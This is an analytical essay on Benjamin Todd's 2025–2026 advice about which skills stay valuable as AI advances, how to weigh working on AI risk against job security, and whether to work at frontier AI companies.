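Personal effectiveness covers productivity, social skills and learning quickly, which are useful in any job and make other skills more valuable. Todd conceded that people often rate AI as more empathetic than humans, but expected more of the remaining work to involve coordination between people, such as three founders who each manage a team of agents. None of the evidence above tests this directly. Personal effectiveness is the safest and least distinctive recommendation, since it would have been good advice in any decade. AI tutors help everyone learn faster, so the ability to learn quickly may not stay scarce.

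Todd used "leadership" to mean entrepreneurship, management, strategy and "true expertise". He argued that as execution gets easier, deciding what to execute matters more, and that people will want a human to be accountable for the decision. METR's results and OpenAI's own account support this. The case for expertise is more mixed. Choosing research problems still looks hard to automate, but designing experiments towards a known goal no longer does. Todd warned that the bar for expertise would keep rising, and recommended it only to people who could reach the forefront quickly and stay there, which is now very hard for a new mathematics student.

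Todd argued that communications and taste should become more valuable because choosing good material matters more when anyone can produce huge amounts of it, and because audiences want a connection with a real person. He also gave a reason for doubt, which is that most people would prefer live musicians at a wedding, but most end up with a recording because it is so much cheaper. The evidence on taste is thin. METR's philosophy test suggests that models still judge some writing worse than people do, but headlines and advertisements get measurable responses within hours, which developers can use to train models through reinforcement learning. A loyal audience is probably better protection against automation than good taste.

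Getting things done in government means knowing whom to persuade and how to get a policy passed. Todd expected this skill to stay valuable because citizens want human decision-makers and governments adopt technology slowly. AI's better scores on coding tasks hardly affect that argument. The difficulty is getting into government, where Todd expected AI to reduce routine civil service work. He recommended the usual entry routes to people who think they can get beyond the junior posts.

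Complex physical skills include data-centre construction, semiconductor work and overseeing surgery. Robots lack training data, and too few exist. Todd estimated that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots, while production was in the millions. If manufacturers made five million in the first year and doubled output every year, their total would pass a billion in the eighth. That gives an apprentice electrician time to train and work for several years, even if robots started performing well tomorrow. AI's progress on office work doesn't weaken this case, and it makes data centres more valuable to build. The main risk is that construction slows, though an electrician can also wire houses.

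### Skills with an uncertain future

Todd was less sure about coding, data science, mathematics and applied science. He thought AI would probably clearly surpass people at coding within five years, even on longer projects. The record so far supports his caution, although agents still fail at plenty of real engineering work. He suggested that spending a month or two learning to code might have become more worthwhile, even if spending years on it had become less so. This still looks sensible for someone who wants to build small tools or check an agent's work.

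Routine office work was also on the list, including administration, translation, straightforward analysis and recalling established facts. These tasks are often short and easy to grade, so the argument about reinforcement learning fully applies to them. Todd noted that in most research, the largest expected effects are on jobs paying about $100,000 to $200,000 in the US. Economist Michael Webb reached this result by comparing patent text with descriptions of job tasks.

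In visual creation, Todd expected image and video tools to improve but thought some artists would use them to produce far more. In predictable manual work, which includes driving and warehouse jobs, self-driving taxis were already spreading, and Todd said mass layoffs of drivers within five years would not be surprising. Warehouses had added many robots without employing fewer people, perhaps because online shopping was growing even faster. METR's tests don't cover visual creation or manual work, so they can't be used to check either forecast.

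### Career steps

Todd suggested finding one new use for AI at work within a week, choosing one of the six groups to develop within a month, and considering a bigger change within three months. He advised people looking for a new job to consider small, growing organisations, where junior staff get varied work sooner. He particularly liked start-ups that apply AI to a practical problem, because they teach several of the recommended skills at once.

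AI may take over the routine work through which juniors used to learn, and the hiring data for young workers in occupations exposed to AI already look bad. Todd advised graduates to look for a good mentor, manage a contractor or start a side project, or else move towards work that depends on physical presence and social skills. A side project is a weak substitute for a salary, so this advice suits people with savings or family support much better than people who need income immediately.

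Todd was wary of long training, such as PhDs and medicine, because the job might change before the student finishes. He still thought that one or two years of training could be worthwhile and that most students should finish college. His wariness is in tension with the fourth test. Skills stay scarce largely because they take a long time to learn, so someone who avoids all long training will mostly learn skills that others can learn too. Paid apprenticeships are one solution, since the trainee earns a wage throughout. The case for medicine is stronger than a general warning suggests, because doctors control professional certification and much of their work is physical.

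### Not everyone can be a manager

Todd acknowledged that demand for human work might be too small to keep wages high for everyone who could do it. Even if people still want art made by humans, he wrote, "not everyone can be an artist". The same is true of managers and founders. Todd expected a few people overseeing many AI agents to replace larger teams. If three people and their agents replace a team of ten, the number of teams has to more than triple for everyone to keep such a job. He thought economic growth would create more organisations, but did not estimate how many.

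Todd says the article is advice for individuals, not a plan for society. This is a fair but incomplete answer. One reader can become a manager without all the others doing so, but the advice becomes less valuable as more people follow it, particularly for skills that anyone can learn at work. Someone who doesn't want to lead or start a company may do better with the electrician's route, which requires neither.

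## From April 2025 to the 2026 book: protecting yourself and doing good

In April 2025, two months before advising readers on how to keep their jobs, Todd published "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" on his Substack. "How to make AGI go well: a summary" had appeared a month earlier, and 80,000 Hours put versions of both on its site. He was writing for people who want their careers to do good, and he asked nearly all of them to consider working on AI.

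In 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks*, Todd argues in six steps for working on those risks. AI that can contribute to scientific research or automate many jobs might arrive by 2030. It could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Change that fast would raise the risk of war between the US and China, of a small group seizing power, and of people losing control of AI. Fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on these dangers, compared with millions on issues such as cancer and climate change. There are jobs to apply for, and the site had collected over 300. Finally, the chance of building such AI is unusually high until around 2030 and then declines, so people should switch soon. If such AI hasn't arrived by then, Todd says, they can return to their previous work.

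That reassurance works for a programmer or a manager, but much less well for a junior doctor who leaves halfway through training. The point about numbers also holds only if the work helps. An extra person usually achieves more in a small field, but Todd had warned in March that it is extremely hard to know whether one is making things better or worse.

His advice depends on people's experience. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, the site's version of the March post, he tells people over about 25 to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Most people at the start of their careers, he says, will need one to three years to build a skill first. He doesn't expect people to switch if they can't do so now, would be far better at something else, or find the argument unconvincing.

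Todd chose the skills in the March post because they help with the risks from AI and keep a person employable through the next wave of automation. The June article is mostly about staying employable. Todd connects this to the risks from AI on the grounds that a well-placed person can do more to help society. This is true, but that person can just as easily choose to stay comfortable instead.

### What changed in the 2026 list

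Todd's book came out in May 2026. In the skills chapter, which 80,000 Hours also published online, he keeps the four tests from June and adds that a skill should be useful in high-impact jobs, quick to learn relative to its value, and transferable.

| Skill | March 2025 | June 2025 | 2026 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for real work | Only as part of a start-up job | One of six groups | First on the list |
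| Looking after yourself | Advice, not a listed skill | Advice, not a listed skill | Listed |
| Operations | Listed as organisation building | No group of its own | Listed |
| AI governance | Listed under policy | No group of its own | Listed |
| Information security | Listed | No group of its own | Listed |
| Expertise on China | An example under policy | No group of its own | Listed |
| Machine learning engineering | Listed, for safety research | Coding has an uncertain future | Listed |
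| Complex physical skills | Not listed | One of six groups | Expected only to keep pace with the economy |

Most of what looks new in 2026 was already in the March post. Todd seems to have merged his two earlier lists rather than found new skills that AI will spare. Self-care is the clearest addition. He argues that ambitious people often burn out, and that about 30% of people in their twenties have a mental health issue. His case for operations is that organisations he rates highly say they are short of people who can recruit, set up finances and run an office. He concedes that AI is automating the routine part of this work, so each team may shrink even if the number of organisations grows.

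Todd downgraded physical work the most. He now tells readers they probably shouldn't retrain as plumbers, because plumbers' pay starts from a lower base and the trade does badly on his other three tests. He still likes data-centre construction, and notes that electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average. But he includes this work only in a secondary list, mainly as a way to earn money to donate.

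The added tests explain this demotion better than AI's progress since June 2025, which has mostly been in office work and so doesn't justify it. An electrician's job is fairly safe from automation, but it offers no obvious way to reduce the risks from AI. Someone reading the chapter only for job security should put physical skills back on the list.

Todd expects almost everyone to accept the general skills he recommends, such as using AI, management and communications, but says his choice of specialist skills reflects his views about which problems are pressing. He recommends expertise on China because Western decision-makers understand the country poorly and will need to coordinate with it on AI, but a reader who cares most about malaria has little reason to develop that expertise. Information security is easier to defend both as a way to protect yourself and as a way to do good. Companies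 badly want people with this skill, and good safety rules at one AI company achieve little if someone can steal its models.

### Three timelines

In the podcast that 80,000 Hours released with the book, Todd told host Zershaaneh Qureshi that he plans around three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years and reach AGI by about 2030, perhaps as early as 2028. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, further scaling becomes too expensive and progress stalls, possibly for decades. In February, Todd had been shocked to hear forecasters with good track records give a 10% chance that companies would automate AI research in 2026.

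For career planning, he cares less about when AGI arrives than about the years in which a person can do the most good. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from the same month, he says these years could continue well after that, so everyone should plan for at least the next five or ten years.

A graduate and a senior official should therefore time their efforts differently. Work may matter more if AGI comes early, because fewer people will be ready. But Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government can help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Suppose the first two scenarios are equally likely, and the same work is worth three times as much in the first. A graduate who concentrates on the first scenario contributes 3 units if it happens, while one who trains for the second contributes 10 if that happens. An official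 with ten times the graduate's influence can already contribute 30 in the first scenario, and would have to triple that influence to contribute as much in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Todd tells people under 24 to focus on career capital and people over 30 to use the skills they have. A graduate who follows this advice risks being too late to help if AGI comes early.

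It is less clear that shorter training is always worthwhile. In March 2025, Todd wrote that spending a year to become 30% more productive was probably a good deal. In the 2026 interview, he said that a 20% gain would make up for the training time in roughly four or five years, so it was worthwhile even for someone planning only five years ahead. That is slightly optimistic if the person achieves nothing during the training year. Over five years, they would do 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without training. Including the training year, a 20% gain takes six years to break even, and a 30% gain takes about four years and four months. Over ten years, the 20% gain increases total output by only 8%.

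The calculation weights every year equally. If the years around AGI matter most, training that finishes just before them is worth more. Even so, someone who expects the fast scenario should be picky about full-time study and prefer a job where they can learn and help at the same time.

### A graduate with three offers

In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd said that there isn't really any solid ground, because the most valuable work keeps moving to whatever AI can't yet do. The book recommends planning for this kind of uncertainty with a plan A, B and Z. Plan A is the person's best guess, plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and plan Z is what they will do if everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with a friend. Writing down plan Z often shows people that failure would be less bad than they feared. If they can't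 find a tolerable plan Z, they should change plan A to something that leaves them better able to take risks later.

Todd compares jobs by their impact, career capital, personal fit and job satisfaction, and by how much they teach a person about which career suits them. A 22-year-old computer science graduate could use these criteria to compare offers of a generalist job at a start-up that applies AI, a five-year PhD in machine learning, and a one-year fellowship in AI policy.

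The start-up is probably best for self-protection. It pays a salary straight away, and the graduate would learn to manage AI agents and get varied work done, skills that are useful in all three timelines. Its direct impact depends on the product and may be small. The fellowship is the quickest route to working on the risks. Todd recommends the Horizon Fellowship, which moves people into policy careers in one or two years, and he expects political skills to be hard to automate for a while. But the fellowship would probably pay less than the start-up and prepare the graduate for a narrower range of jobs.

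The PhD fares worst in the fast scenario, because the student would finish after AGI had arrived. If progress stalls, it could be the best of the three, since the graduate would have rare expertise and plenty of time to use it. The comparison would also change if the supervisor worked on AI safety, because the student could then do useful research well before finishing.

Both aims therefore count against an ordinary PhD unless the graduate expects slow progress, but they can favour different choices between the other two offers. Someone with debts and no family support should take the start-up, while someone who mainly wants to reduce the risks should take the fellowship if they would be good at it. Todd thinks it is better to excel at something for two years than to be mediocre at something directly relevant for four, so a graduate who would hate policy work should choose the start-up even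 if reducing the risks is their main aim. The danger is that they never leave, because their salary rises, they take out a mortgage, and they keep postponing the move into AI safety. Todd suggests reassessing after a year or two, but this helps only if the graduate seriously considers leaving.

### Does doing good cost job security?

Qureshi asked Todd whether the research and engineering jobs he recommends are the ones AI will automate first. Todd replied with his bottleneck argument and added that engineers are now busier than ever reviewing code written by agents. People can stay in such jobs while their value rises, and move later into jobs where customers want a human.

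Todd also doubts that anyone needs a job that will still be safe in 40 years, because by then either there will have been a catastrophe or society will probably be rich enough to meet everyone's material needs. This is a reasonable argument about 2066, but it doesn't cover the difficult years in between. Todd thinks unemployment of around 10% could be quite likely, and a safety researcher laid off in 2029 couldn't live on wealth that arrives in 2040. People who take the riskier, more useful job need a good plan Z more than anyone else, which is one reason to build up some savings first.

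### Jobs at AI companies

The leading AI companies offer high pay and valuable experience and do some of the best safety research, but they are also building the systems that Todd worries about. In the skills chapter, he warns that work on frontier AI may speed up progress without making society better prepared. He advises people who learn machine learning to apply it to safety, or to use existing AI on important social problems.

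80,000 Hours has nevertheless listed jobs at these companies. Raymond Arnold (2024) objected in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, pointing out that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the board now included only OpenAI's safety and information security roles. This answers only part of the objection, because a safety researcher also helps a company to recruit and to reassure the public.

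The argument intensified in autumn 2026. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon said publicly that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention in the following days. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained leaving Anthropic for METR by arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

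In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed a letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had trained on his work. He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

Todd had raised a similar worry in his May interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He also said that people come to resemble their colleagues, and that those who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years.

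But he also gave the main arguments for staying. Researchers inside a company can get their ideas into its products, and even a few worried employees might make easy improvements or raise the alarm. He found the prospect of a leading company where nobody cared about safety frightening. Safety research sometimes makes AI more capable too, but he thought a world without it would be worse. He thought the disagreement was largely about how likely catastrophe is. People who think alignment research is hopeless want an indefinite pause and see work at the companies as useless or harmful. Those who think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe are keener to work inside the companies to improve the odds.

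Events since then support both sides. The Anthropic employees who backed Coxon's warning attracted notice because they still worked there. Benton's move shows that a researcher can leave and keep working on safety. Todd said that METR had at least 20 useful projects and enough staff for only two or three, so outside organisations can use more people. He wants anyone joining an AI company to have a concrete strategy that they couldn't carry out elsewhere, and suggests making written commitments to blunt friends about what they will do if the company crosses a line. Many applicants wouldn't have such a strategy, and Bengio's advice is right for them.

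The case for taking an ordinary development job in the hope of being a good influence is even weaker. Todd estimated that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, while 100,000 to a million work on making it more capable. One more developer adds little to the danger, but the same person would increase the safety workforce by a percentage 50 to 1,000 times larger than they would increase the development workforce.

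### Competing for places

Todd describes how to switch to working on AI risk in about three months. People take a short course, choose a broad kind of work, ask people in the field how to prepare, apply for jobs and fellowships, and finish a small project to show employers. He says many people have made dramatic changes this way, but admits that many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants.

By 2026 the job board listed around 1,000 openings, while 80,000 Hours says it has over 500,000 newsletter subscribers, or about 500 per opening. Most subscribers won't apply, and many openings require skills that few of them have. But if an almost equally good candidate would have taken the job, the person hired adds only the difference between what the two would achieve. Someone who takes a policy fellowship mainly as a shelter from automation might do harm by displacing a more committed applicant.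 Learning to use AI at work doesn't displace anyone in this way.

The problem is smaller in neglected areas. Todd told SuperDataScience that perhaps 20 researchers specialise in how AI could concentrate power. Founding an organisation creates places for others, though he doesn't think it suits most people. People who apply widely and get no offers can spend a year or two building skills at a start-up, in government or on another cause.

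### Helping without changing jobs

For people who can't switch, Todd's first suggestion is to donate. He finds it odd that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem give to malaria charities instead, and says METR could use more money for staff and computing power. He treats a well-paid, harmless job combined with donations as a lower bound on the good someone can do, since even $3,000 or $4,000 given to prevent malaria can save a life. Someone who already has a year's expenses saved can donate with little loss of security.

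He also suggests correcting misconceptions about AI and building political support for a pause of a year or two if AI begins to accelerate its own development. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recommends specific steps: talking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting views on social media, and writing to, calling or visiting elected representatives. He argues that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but don't yet treat this as a top priority. He says one person's letter will have a modest effect, but writing it takes only an evening.

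Todd's other suggestion is to stay in a field such as global health and become the person there who knows how to use AI well. Unlike the advice above, this makes the reader's own job safer.
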